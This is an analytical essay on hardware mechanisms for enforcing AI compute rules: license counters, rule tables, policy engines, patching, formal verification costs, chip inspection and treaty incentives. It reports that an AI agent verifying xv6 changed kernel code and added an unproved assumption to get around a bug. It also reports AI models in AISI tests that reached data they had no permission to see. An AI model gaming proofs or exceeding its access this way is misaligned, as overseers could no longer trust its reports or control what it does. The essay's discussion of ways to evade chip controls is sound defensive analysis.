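The best evidence about enclosures comes from small devices that guard cryptographic keys. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such devices, and knew of no public break of any of them. They also note that attackers had broken an older IBM cryptographic coprocessor. They think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures but can't estimate what it would cost per device. Without that cost, c, nobody can yet calculate how well an enclosure would protect 10,000 chips.

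An intact enclosure also doesn't stop malicious data, because the policy engine has to read workloads, packages and logs that pass through the enclosure's permitted connections. If one of them triggers a software flaw, an attacker can exploit it without touching the mesh.

### AI-assisted flaw discovery in 2026

AI systems made software flaws much easier to find in 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, many of them critical. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the details of most because more than 99% were still unpatched.

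Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its model's reputation, so outside evidence is useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on its own live systems. Several models found and exploited critical flaws that the institute hadn't known about, and the most capable combined flaws to reach data they had no permission to see. AISI also reports that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased.

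After finding a flaw, an attacker must still turn it into a working attack. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe Mythos Preview as a large advance in this step. They were most concerned that it could combine several partial attacks into a complete one.

Defenders have the same tools. Anthropic gave some of them early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) says that the model reportedly helped find 271 flaws in Firefox, while an earlier Claude model had found 22. The severity of the 271 is not public, and the two searches may have involved different amounts of effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that government teams using AI models found 407 problems in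 the public code of nine departments and have since patched hundreds of vulnerabilities.

None of these tests involved a license counter or a guarantee processor. Browsers and operating systems are far larger than either, so the results don't show how many flaws a small, carefully written program would have. Ansari describes a closer case, in which automated tools rediscovered flaws that people had found by hand in the isolated environments of simple microcontrollers.

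Cheaper discovery lowers F for logic flaws but leaves the laboratory cost of each physical edit about the same. If F fell from $10 million to $1 million in the earlier example, the logic attack on 10,000 chips would cost $1.2 million instead of $10.2 million. The physical attack would still cost at least $300 million.

In the flaw-density model, an attacker can exploit only the flaws they find. If they find a share f of the flaws, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−fdL). At one flaw per 20,000 lines, raising f from 10% to 50% increases that chance from 39% to 92% for 100,000 lines of code, and from 1% to 5% for 2,000 lines.

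Designers of a fixed circuit can use the best AI tools available to search it for flaws before manufacture. Attackers can repeat the search with better tools for as long as the chip is in service, and the designers can't correct the flaws the attackers find.

### Patches

Supporters of programmable designs can reply that issuers can patch a policy engine but not a circuit. If the off-switch's signature check has a flaw, every chip with that design keeps it. The manufacturer can correct the next generation, but O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator lasts around three years, so a rule against large training runs could be ineffective for that long.

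The flaw-density model gives a rough estimate of the value of patching. At one flaw per 20,000 lines, the small circuit has a 9.5% chance of containing a flaw. If an attacker finds it halfway through the chip's five-year life, the chip is exposed for the remaining 913 days. Multiplying the two gives an average exposure of about 87 days.

The policy engine has five flaws on average. Suppose attackers find all of them at different times, and the issuers sign each patch on the day of discovery. Owners can still delay installing each patch while they use up their old licenses. With weekly licenses and one in reserve, each flaw stays open for up to 14 days, for a total of up to 70 days. With 30-day licenses, the total is up to 300 days.

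The larger program could therefore be slightly safer than the circuit if flaws are patched quickly, but it would be much less safe if they are patched slowly. The 70-day figure understates the policy engine's risk because it leaves out the time needed to write a fix, test it and collect the signatures. Four extra days per flaw would raise the total to 90 days. The 70-day figure also depends on someone reporting each flaw, but an owner who wants to evade the rule would keep the discovery secret.

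Browser users generally want security patches because the patches protect them, but the owner of a restricted chip may prefer to keep the flaw. The issuer can require the patch before granting the next license, but if the flaw lets the owner change the code that checks licenses, the owner can ignore the requirement. The patch then protects the chips that nobody has exploited yet, and the issuer needs physical access to recover the others.

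The ability to patch also adds to the attack surface. The chip needs a package loader and a stored list of signers, and the signers must guard their keys for as long as the chips are in use. Patches can't repair a weak enclosure or a faulty measuring circuit, although new code might detect some false readings by comparing them with other measurements.

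## What it costs to verify each design

A fixed circuit has to be right before manufacture, and every patch to a policy engine is new code that someone has to check. Verifying a design means gathering evidence, ideally a mathematical proof, on three questions:

- Does the design meet its specification?
- Does the manufactured chip match the design?
- Does the rule say what its authors meant?

The design, the manufactured chip and the limit set on it each need separate evidence. A proof about the design can't rule out a backdoor added at the factory, and a flawless chip will still enforce the wrong limit if an official typed 10^16 cycles instead of 10^15.

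### Proving a license counter correct

The specification of a license counter is short. For one block of the embedded off-switch, engineers would need to prove four main properties:

1. The block does no work when its allowance is zero.
2. The allowance rises only when a license arrives with a valid signature on the current nonce.
3. No license raises the allowance twice.
4. Every valid license for the current nonce raises the allowance by the full amount.

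They also need to prove that the allowance starts at zero and falls by one with each cycle of work. A counter that never fell would satisfy the four main properties and still let a chip run forever on one license. Property 4 protects the owner, because a circuit that never did any work would satisfy all the other requirements.

Property 4 can fail if the register overflows, which is easy to overlook. A 50-bit register holds up to about 1.13 × 10^15 cycles, enough for one license of 10^15. Suppose an owner renews with 5 × 10^14 cycles left. The sum, 1.5 × 10^15, wraps around to about 3.7 × 10^14, so the owner has used a valid license and has fewer cycles than before. A 51-bit register could hold two full licenses, and the block could withhold its next nonce until the register had room for another license.

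Testing might miss such an error. The allowance and the nonce alone have 2^178 possible combinations, so engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 44.2% of the AI-written circuits that passed every supplied test failed formal verification. This shows how much a set of tests can miss, though it is weak evidence about circuits designed by experienced engineers.

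Hardware model checking covers all the combinations without trying them one by one. It works by induction:

1. The tool confirms that the property holds when the chip powers on.
2. It translates the circuit's gates into a logical formula that relates the bits stored now, the inputs, and the bits stored one clock cycle later.
3. It adds the claim that the property holds now and fails one cycle later.
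4. A solver searches for values that make the whole formula true. If none exist, no input can ever break the property.

If the solver finds such values, they may describe a state the chip can never reach. For example, the bit that means "signature valid" might be set even though the block has received no signature. The engineers then have to exclude that state. One method, k-induction, assumes that the property has held for several cycles in a row, which rules out many false alarms. Another, IC3, looks for extra facts it can prove about the circuit, such as "this bit is set only after the signature circuit has finished". *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports that researchers have used both methods to verify several RISC-V processor designs.

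The signature circuit is the hard part to verify. It takes up about 90% of a block's gates, and it performs thousands of multiplications on numbers about 256 bits long to check one ECDSA signature. Nearly every input bit can affect the upper bits of a product, so the solver has few shortcuts.

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by splitting the proof. They first treat the signature circuit as a black box that outputs yes or no, and prove that the rest of the block responds correctly to either output. This part is small enough for a model checker. They then prove that the circuit computes ECDSA by comparing it with a reference program. According to *FormalRTL* (2026), engineers in industry rely heavily on reference programs in C or C++ for such comparisons. They must also prove that the reference program follows the mathematical definition of ECDSA.

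No such proof covers the assumptions that nobody can forge an ECDSA signature without the private key and that the random number generator, whose output depends on electrical noise, doesn't repeat itself. Property 3 depends on both.

The firmware counter has nearly the same properties, but the proof must also cover the boot code and all other firmware that can write to the allowance.

### Checking a rule table

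Engineers can prove a fixed evaluator correct once, because its logic never changes. Cheang and colleagues' 41-second proof of a memory-protection checker suggests that the comparison logic would be easy to verify. The circuit that accepts new tables would take more work because it also contains a signature check.

A correct evaluator will still apply a bad table, so each new table needs a check of its own. A solver can do most of this. Take the earlier example of a table whose slowing row comes before its stopping row, where c is the number of cycles since the last license:

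| Row | Comparison | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c ≥ 9 × 10^14 | Slow down |
| 2 | c ≥ 10^15 | Stop |
| Default | | Run normally |

Row 2 takes effect only when its own comparison is true and row 1's is false. The solver therefore looks for a value of c that satisfies both of these conditions:

c ≥ 10^15 and c < 9 × 10^14

Together they would require 10^15 to be less than 9 × 10^14, which is false. No value of c satisfies them, so row 2 is unreachable and the chip never stops.

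If the issuer swaps the rows, the slowing row takes effect when c ≥ 9 × 10^14 and c < 10^15. The solver finds a value that meets both conditions, such as c = 9 × 10^14, so both rows can now take effect.

To find conflicts, the solver searches for a measurement that matches two rows with different actions. In the corrected table, c = 10^15 matches both rows. This conflict is harmless because the stopping row comes first, but the solver can't distinguish harmless conflicts from harmful ones, so a person has to approve each conflict or change the table.

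A check for lockout also needs a description of lawful use. Under rule A, lawful use means c < 10^15, and the solver searches for a lawful value that stops the chip. If someone mistakenly typed 10^14 into the stopping row, the solver would return c = 10^14, and the issuer would learn before signing that every chip would stop after 14 hours instead of six days. The circuit's range limits would not catch this mistake, because 10^14 is within them.

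Amazon Web Services (AWS) already uses this kind of analysis for Cedar, its language for access rules. AWS explains that a solver can determine whether a policy could ever let someone other than a resource's owner view that resource. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a "denies-all" check, which finds policies that refuse every request, the most extreme form of lockout. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications and found possible mistakes in three.

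Each of Torlak's queries took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. Checking a 16-row table would take 16 queries for unreachable rows, 120 for conflicts between pairs of rows, and a few for lockout, which at the same speed is less than ten seconds in total. The real time would probably be shorter, because rows that compare one number with a threshold are simpler than Cedar policies.

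The checking software can also be wrong. Torlak found subtle bugs in the translation from policies to formulas while proving it correct in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Her proof did not cover the solver, so users still have to trust it.

### Policy code and Rice's theorem

A policy engine needs one large proof for the parts that stay the same and another proof for each policy. The large proof covers the package loader, the signature and version checks, the software that runs policies, and the barrier that stops policies from accessing the keys. It must also show that the links close if a policy never returns a decision.

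H. G. Rice's 1953 theorem limits how much of the work of checking individual policies anyone can automate. If some programs have a certain property in their behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

If policies can run arbitrary programs, no checker can always tell whether a policy will ever approve a training run above 10^26 operations. For any program P, someone could write a policy that first runs P and then approves everything. That policy would approve such a run if and only if P finishes. A checker that always worked could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

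The theorem rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove particular policies correct. They can also build a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", and the issuers can refuse to sign any policy that gets that answer. The issuers could also require each policy's author to supply a proof, because a computer can check a finished proof even when finding it was hard.

Strictly, the theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory, but a guarantee processor has a fixed amount. This makes little practical difference, since a policy with one megabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000 possible states.

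A restricted language helps much more. If every loop and list has a maximum length, a tool can turn any policy into a finite formula. *Cedar* (2024) describes a language limited so that its policies translate fully into formulas a solver can analyze. The policy that closes a chip's links after four refused connections in a week would fit such a language. The solver would search for four refusal times within seven days after which the links stay open.

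A solver that is guaranteed to finish may still take too long to be useful. Rule C's operation log can have a million entries, and a formula covering all of them might be too large to solve in practice. A better approach is to use a proof assistant to show once that merging two logs of any length never loses or double-counts operations.

Some policies have no exact specification to verify against. If a policy uses a classifier to recognize AI training, engineers can prove that the classifier's code doesn't crash or leak data, but not that it recognizes all training, because nobody has precisely defined which computations count as training.

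### Whether the rule matches its authors' intent

The same problem affects simpler rules to a lesser degree. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. If officials count this as two operations and the engineers count it as one, the chip will allow twice as many operations as officials intended under rule C. Every proof would still succeed, because the error is in the specification.

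Automated tools can at least make such errors easier to notice. The issuers can use a solver to generate examples just above and below a limit and show them to the officials who wrote the rule. They can also run a new policy on logs from past training runs and compare its decisions with what the officials expected. Another check is to insert deliberate mistakes into the design and repeat the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the property is probably too weak.

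### Measured and forecast effort

The lifetime cost of verifying a design is:

C = E + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Here E is the effort needed to verify the evaluator or engine, and each u is the effort needed to verify one update. A license counter has no updates on the chip, so verifying it takes only E. The issuer's server applies any new rules, and it needs its own checks.

The best-documented case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs isolated from one another, as a policy engine must also do. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the verification effort at about 22 person-years. That is about 400 lines of code per person-year.

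At seL4's rate, the 2,000-line counter assumed earlier would take about 5 person-years to verify, and the 100,000-line policy engine about 250. These are rough extrapolations. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* cites a study suggesting that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved, so the policy engine might take even more work.

Updates can also take a lot of work to verify. When the seL4 team added one feature, reply capabilities, re-verification took about a person-year. If a policy engine as small as seL4 received ten updates that each took a person-year, they would add ten person-years to the initial 22, for a total of 32.

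Updates could take much less work with a restricted language. Torlak modeled and proved five analyses of Cedar policies in one work day, building on a framework she had already proved correct. Each extension of that framework to cover new language features took four to eight days. At eight days per update, ten updates would add only about 0.4 person-years to the engine's 22.

The delay from verification may matter more than its cost. If the issuers want to close a security hole within days, they can't wait for a person-year of proof work. They would have to sign an unproved patch or leave the hole open until the proof is done.

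Cedar's developers check their production code by testing it against a formally verified model, which takes less work than proving the code itself correct but gives a weaker guarantee. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* describes a 1,673-line model of Cedar and 5,714 lines of proofs about it. The hardest proof took 18 person-days. The production code is a separate Rust program of 24,915 lines, including many tests. Each night the developers run both versions on millions of random inputs and compare the results. Before that comparison, work on the model and its proofs had already exposed four bugs in the component that checks policies for errors, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024).

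Random comparison is good at finding common mistakes, but not rare ones or deliberate backdoors. At five million inputs a night, a mistake that affects one input in a billion would take about 200 nights to find. A backdoor that responds only to one 64-bit value would probably never be found. Rival states would therefore have reason to demand a proof about the code that runs on the chip.

Petrie and Aarne say that the security logic on the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs appears to be formally verified, citing a paper by the software company AdaCore on Nvidia's use of SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language that supports proof. They don't say how much effort this took. Nvidia's apparent use of formal verification suggests that a leading chip manufacturer could verify license firmware, but not that anyone has done so.

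The available forecasts for on-chip checks mostly cover developing them rather than proving them correct. Petrie estimates that robust license firmware would take six calendar months but doesn't specify the team size. The flexHEG estimates are in person-years but include design work.

| Work | Effort | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, verification | About 22 person-years | Reported |
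| seL4, re-verification after one new feature | About 1 person-year | Reported |
| Cedar, hardest single proof | 18 person-days | Reported |
| Cedar, five policy analyses | 1 work day | Reported |
| License firmware, robust version | 6 months | Forecast, calendar time |
| Review of existing network cards and processors for flexHEG | 2–4 person-years | Forecast |
| Guarantee processor block | 10–40 person-years | Forecast |
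| Language for describing AI workloads, with its checking system | About 20 person-years | Forecast |
| Tools that translate accelerator programs into that language | About 4 person-years | Forecast |

The last three rows add up to 34–64 person-years, not including the work of writing policies. Petrie and Aarne want outside experts to attack and audit the finished processor block, but they don't mention a complete mathematical proof of it. If the issuers wanted one, it would probably take additional work.

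### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems have begun to change these costs, but *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) gives an example of a theorem from seL4 that two reasoning models failed to prove. The models recognized the project but misused one of its specialized proof commands.

By September, Kaashoek and Zeldovich at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used AI agents to verify the whole 6,657-line kernel of xv6, a teaching operating system. Their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), reports that the project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof and supporting files. The proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Verification exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of RISC-V processors.

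Even if both researchers had worked on it every day, they would have spent less than one person-year, compared with 22 for the slightly larger seL4. At that rate, the 100,000-line policy engine would take about 14 person-years instead of 250, though nobody has shown that the method works at that size. The comparison also somewhat overstates how much the AI agents helped, because the researchers could build on 17 years of other people's work since seL4.

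The time saved on updates may be more important. Each time the researchers changed and recompiled xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. At that speed, issuers could verify a small emergency patch before signing it. Changes to the specification took longer, since they affected many existing proofs.

The xv6 theorems don't cover two guarantees that an on-chip check would need. The first is that the system keeps making progress, which is the kind of guarantee property 4 requires. The second is that one program can't leak data to another, which a policy engine that reads a developer's secrets would have to ensure.

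People still had to design the main abstractions and make sure the theorems meant something. For a time, the theorem about surviving power failures was empty because it assumed every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this problem in a long project document, but the researchers noticed it only after asking whether the work was finished. In another case, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it hadn't recognized.

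*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) reports a similar result for software that translates programs into native code as they run, as some WebAssembly runtimes do. AI agents under one researcher's guidance wrote a small JavaScript engine of about 6,500 lines and proved in four weeks that no program can crash it. The proof is about 75 times as long as the code. Ebner doesn't prove that the engine computes the right answers, so a similar proof for a policy engine could leave wrong decisions undetected. He had not yet released the proof, so others could not check it.

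For hardware, *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* describes tools that use a language model to suggest the extra facts a model checker needs. The model checker tests every suggestion, so a bad one wastes time but can't make a false proof succeed.

This separation between finding and checking a proof could be especially useful to rival states. No state would have to trust the proof's author, whether a person or an AI system, because each could check the proof on its own computers. For xv6, this takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. But each state's experts would also have to read the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. For xv6's main theorem, these take up 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines for the processor model.

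### Inspecting manufactured chips

A proof about a design applies to a chip only if the factory followed that design. Rival states could check this by taking chips apart. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips, and Petrie proposes a similar check for the off-switch.

The inspectors would choose chips after manufacture, perhaps from working data centers, so that the manufacturer couldn't prepare special ones for inspection. Each state could contribute a secret random number to the selection so that neither could steer it. A laboratory would then remove one layer of a chip at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and use software to compare the images with the published layout. This destroys the chip, so the states could inspect only a sample.

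If a fraction f of the chips contains an alteration that the inspectors would recognize, the chance of finding at least one altered chip in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − f)^n. The table shows the sample size needed for a 95% chance and the cost of those chips at $30,000 each, excluding laboratory costs.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect | Value of chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
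| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

For rule C, inspectors could ignore very rare alterations. If 0.1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster were altered, those 100 chips would need about 79 years to perform 10^26 operations. Inspecting a sample gives much less assurance when the goal is to protect a model's weights, because a thief may need only one altered device.

Changes made at the factory are often easier to catch by sampling than changes made later. A factory prints every chip of one design from the same set of masks, the stencils for its circuits. A backdoor in the masks appears on every chip, so inspecting a single chip could reveal it. To alter only some chips, the manufacturer would have to use a second set of masks or edit chips individually.

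Small, regular circuits are easier to inspect because inspectors have fewer features to compare and can compare identical parts with one another. An off-switch block has about 40,000 transistors. If a chip contains thousands of copies of the block with the same layout, software can flag any copy that differs from the rest. A policy engine has many different parts, so an extra circuit is easier to hide in it.

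Petrie and Aarne suggest that field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips with a uniform grid of reconfigurable circuits, might therefore be easier to check. The states could load a publicly audited configuration after manufacture. They could also vary where the logic sits on the grid, so that a manufacturer planting a backdoor wouldn't know which part to target. However, the configuration would need protection against tampering, like any other stored code.

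The off-switch loses some of this advantage because its blocks are scattered across the accelerator. To confirm that no path bypasses them, inspectors would have to examine the layout of the whole chip, including the manufacturer's trade secrets. A guarantee processor on a separate chiplet is more complicated, but its designers could publish everything about it without revealing how the accelerator works. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the accelerator can't run without the chiplet.

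Images can also miss alterations. A factory can change a transistor's behavior by changing the impurities in the silicon, without changing the transistor's outline. It could use this to make a random number generator predictable, which would let an owner reuse old licenses. Inspectors would need slower methods to detect such a change, and they could check a larger share of a smaller circuit with those methods.

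## Combining a fixed core with programmable rules

A designer can put the most important guarantee in a fixed circuit small enough to prove correct and inspect, and use signed code for the rules most likely to change. FlexHEG already separates one function in this way. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and response mechanism apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely, which means that bad policy code could stop a chip but not destroy it.

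### A chip with three layers

This chip is an invented example that combines parts from several proposals.

The first layer is a hardwired license counter, which enforces rule A. It adds 10^15 cycles to the allowance when a valid license arrives and stops the arithmetic units when the allowance reaches zero. It subtracts only the cycles in which those units run, so the owner doesn't lose allowance when another layer pauses the chip.

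The second layer is a fixed evaluator with a signed rule table. The table holds the chip list for rule B and the operation limit for rule C. Policy code can read both but can't change them.

The third layer is policy code in a sandbox. It keeps the operation log for rule C, and a fixed circuit encrypts that log for other approved chips. It can affect the accelerator only by sending one number a second to another fixed circuit:

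| Number | Requested action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Run normally |
| 1 | Run at half speed |
| 2 | Close all links to other chips |
| 3 | Pause the arithmetic units |

The circuit treats any other number, or a missing one, as a request to pause. No request can add to the allowance, open a link that the table forbids, or write to the accelerator's memory.

The last restriction protects the owner against sabotage. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might use a backdoor to introduce unpredictable errors into a rival's AI development, and compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Compromised policy code in this chip could halt a training run but couldn't quietly corrupt the results.

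The short list also limits leaks. An outsider who can see whether the chip is running, slowed, disconnected or paused learns at most two bits a second. At that rate, leaking a model with 405 billion two-byte parameters would take about 100,000 years. But a 256-bit secret key would leak in about two minutes, so the sandbox must not be able to read any keys.

### How the layers combine

In the truth table below, 1 means a layer permits work and 0 means it doesn't. The last two columns show two ways to combine the layers.

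| License counter | Rule table | Policy code | Every layer must permit | Any layer may permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Runs | Runs |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Stops | Runs |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Stops | Runs |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Stops | Runs |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Stops | Runs |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Stops | Runs |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Stops | Runs |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Stops | Stops |

If every layer must permit work, an attacker who takes over the policy engine can stop lawful work by setting the engine's output to 0. Setting it to 1 won't keep the chip running once the allowance is gone, because the counter still stops it. If permission from any one layer is enough, an output of 1 keeps the chip running forever, so the chip is only as secure as its weakest layer. But this design also prevents a single faulty layer from stopping a lawful owner's work.

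A check that has to withstand a hostile owner must therefore allow work only when all three layers permit it. But not every rule is protected by all three. Only the policy code can total a training run's operations, so an attacker who breaks that code can get around rule C even if the other layers are sound.

A rule gets a second defense only if two components check the same thing. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which two rival blocs each supply a processor built to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible.

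Suppose each processor has an independent 1% chance of permitting a forbidden job and a 1% chance of refusing a lawful one. Two processors would both permit a forbidden job 0.01% of the time, but the device would lock on about 2% of lawful jobs. With three processors and majority voting, each error would occur about 0.03% of the time. Petrie and Aarne caution that using several manufacturers may make it more likely that one compromised processor sabotages the chip. A majority vote should overrule a single bad output, so the danger is probably greatest if the compromised processor can also interfere with the data or the power supply.

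### Adding a floor

A fixed floor guarantees the owner some minimum speed. Let L, T and P now be the highest speeds that the license counter, table and policy code permit, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). Without a floor, the chip runs at the lowest of the three:

speed = min(L, T, P)

The designers can place a floor f under the policy code alone or under all three layers:

- Policy floor: speed = min(L, T, max(f, P))
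- Full floor: speed = max(f, min(L, T, P))

With a policy floor of 10%, faulty code can slow a licensed chip to a tenth of its speed but can't stop it. The floor also means that rule C no longer stops a training run completely. After reaching the limit, a cluster of 100,000 chips could perform another 10^26 operations in about 290 days. The issuer could still end the run by withholding licenses.

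A full floor also protects the owner if the issuer refuses a license, loses its key or signs a bad table, much like the irrevocable baseline rulesets proposed for flexHEG. But the issuer could not shut chips off completely, so a smuggler with 100,000 unlicensed chips would always have the computing power of 10,000 licensed ones.

The designers could apply the floor to arithmetic but not to links. Unlicensed chips would then work only on their own, which would make them nearly useless for training a large model. But faulty policy code could still close the links, so the floor would not protect a lawful developer's large training run.

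### Rules A, B and C under three failures

Rule B already keeps a group of chips far below rule C's limit, so the issuer would rarely need both rules on one chip. For chips that train large models, the table would turn off rule B's link limit and leave the policy code to enforce rule C. The results below assume that every layer must permit work and that a different key signs the updates to each layer.

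| Rule | Policy code broken | Table wrong | License key stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10^15 cycles per license | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| B: at most 255 named partners | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| C: 10^26 operations per training run | Fails, but licenses still limit total use | Holds if the policy code has its own copy of the limit | Holds until someone finds a flaw in the installed policy |

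Under rule A, broken policy code or a wrong table can stop the chip early but can't extend its allowance. A stolen license key removes the limit, but the table still restricts the chip's links. Under rule B, a thief with 100,000 chips could run them indefinitely, but only in about 390 separate groups.

**Rule B.** The policy code can close a link but can't open one, so breaking the policy code doesn't enlarge the group. A wrong table might turn off the link limit, so the policy code could count the chip's partners itself and request a closure when there are more than 255. Even without this second check, the license counter would stop the chips when their allowances ran out.

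**Rule C.** If the policy code is broken, the issuer can fall back on its own license records. At the training rate assumed earlier, one license for each of 100,000 chips covers about 2 × 10^25 operations in total, so five per chip cover about 10^26. The issuer could grant each chip five licenses and require independent evidence about the training run before granting a sixth. This limit is crude because it also counts unrelated work, and it depends on the assumed rate. At an H100's peak rate for 8-bit operations, five licenses per chip would cover about 5 × 10^26 operations.

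A wrong operation limit in the table does less harm if the policy code has its own copy and applies the lower of the two. An entry ten times too high then has no effect, but one ten times too low still stops lawful runs early.

A stolen license key causes a slower failure. A thief can sign licenses that name an old minimum version of the policy code, so the chip never has to update. Any flaw in the installed version then stays unpatched for as long as the owner wants.

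### Whether layers shrink what must be trusted

A possible objection is that this chip has more parts that must be trusted than any of the three designs alone. It reads licenses, tables and policy packages, and each needs its own signature check, key and protection against old versions. The request circuit and the exchange of logs add more interfaces. An attacker who controls one chip might be able to use the logs to exploit a flaw in the policy engine of every chip it communicates with.

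The objection is right about the total, but each rule depends on only part of it. Rule A depends on the counter, its signature circuit, the enforcement point and the barrier that isolates them from the policy engine. With the figures invented earlier for illustration, a 2,000-line counter has a 9.5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and a 100,000-line policy engine has a 99.3% chance. If the barrier and request circuit add 500 lines to what rule A depends on, the chance of an exploitable flaw there rises to 11.8%. Layering is much safer for rule A than enforcing it in policy code, but slightly less safe than using a counter alone. It does not reduce what rule C depends on.

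Even this limited benefit disappears if the layers share too much. A designer might save space by using one signature circuit for all three, but then one flaw would let an attacker forge licenses, tables and policies. The chip also shouldn't lower its voltage to meet a request to run at half speed. In the Plundervolt attack on Intel's SGX, attackers used software control of the processor's voltage to cause errors in protected programs. Slowing the memory system, as in the Princeton simulations, would avoid that risk.

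Adding layers also causes more unwanted stoppages. If each layer independently works 99.9% of the time, one layer blocks lawful use for about 9 hours a year and three block it for about 26. An issuer that needs only rule A has little reason to accept the other two layers.

### Staged deployment

The layers can be introduced at different times. Petrie proposes starting with his 2024 firmware counter and moving to a hardware version in new chips after two to four years, keeping the same license format.

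It may be hard to get the firmware onto chips already sold. A government might be able to compel owners to install it. If not, Petrie suggests making installation a condition for keeping the warranty or a "presumption of approval" on future chip purchases. The chip would then sign a report showing that it can no longer load the old firmware. These incentives work on companies that want to buy more chips legally, but they wouldn't work on a smuggler, who could keep running the old firmware without a license check.

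Petrie also wants outside researchers to attack the design, since manufacturers may care more about keeping costs low. Manufacturers could pay rewards for reported flaws, and governments could relax export controls on the chips if nobody found a serious one.

Petrie's later design changes the license format. An issuer can sign the 2024 licenses months in advance, but the main version of the 2025 embedded off-switch needs a signature on a fresh nonce from every block. For a chip with 1,000 blocks, the ECDSA signatures alone take 64 kilobytes, and the issuer can't prepare them before the chip generates its nonces. The application form and decision process could stay the same, but the license files and delivery software would have to change. The variant that gives each block a permanent ID and a license count is closer to the original format.

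At the end of the 2025 paper, Petrie suggests that the blocks could later support richer rules. A license might permit only certain model weights or approved workloads, and each block might sign a record of the computations it allowed. These records would form an audit log that is hard to falsify.

Both ideas need parts that the main design leaves out. A block that controls an adder cannot identify a model from the numbers being added, so another component would have to identify the weights and signal the block. That component would be much like a policy engine, with the blocks acting as its enforcement points. To sign records, each block would also need a secret key, whereas the current design resists probing partly because its blocks hold no secrets. Because the blocks are fixed circuits, the new functions would be available only on later chips.

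Petrie and colleagues outline a plan that starts with programmable devices. Companies already want to protect their models from theft, so they might combine existing encryption features with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras would provide early physical security, and the server could erase its startup code if sensors detected an intruder. Governments might later require such systems in some foreign data centers, then use them to verify an international agreement while experts from each side examined the design. Petrie and colleagues admit that rivals couldn't fully trust this first generation, because no international body would have watched its production.

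A three-layer chip could eventually combine the two approaches. But while the license counter is still firmware, anyone who holds the manufacturer's signing key can change it, and the same key may also protect the policy code. The layers become properly separate only when the counter is built in hardware.

### Domestic oversight

A firmware license counter suits domestic oversight best, with the issuer's server applying the more complicated rules. A domestic company has to hide any cheating from inspectors and whistleblowers, and courts can restrain the issuer. Petrie and Aarne think even software checks backed by existing processor security features may be enough in this setting.

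A firmware flaw is easy to exploit discreetly. A company could buy details of one from an outside researcher and exploit it across a whole cluster without breaking a seal. If inspectors noticed, the company could claim it was an ordinary bug. A hardwired counter would make this harder, but it could only be built into new chips.

### Treaty verification

For treaty verification, the best match is a policy engine that signs certificates but cannot stop the chip. It protects the secrecy of a state's AI program, and rivals cannot use it to shut down the state's data centers.

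Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to argue that such an agreement could last. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe have a value of 0. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, D the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and Q the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if:

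W × (1 − D) × Q < 1

With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if Q is above 74%. Under verification alone, the other state can respond as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps Q fairly close to 50%. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way around them gets a longer head start, because its rival's chips are still restricted. Cheating would be worth 0.81 if Q were 60% under verification, and 1.22 if Q were 90% under enforcement.

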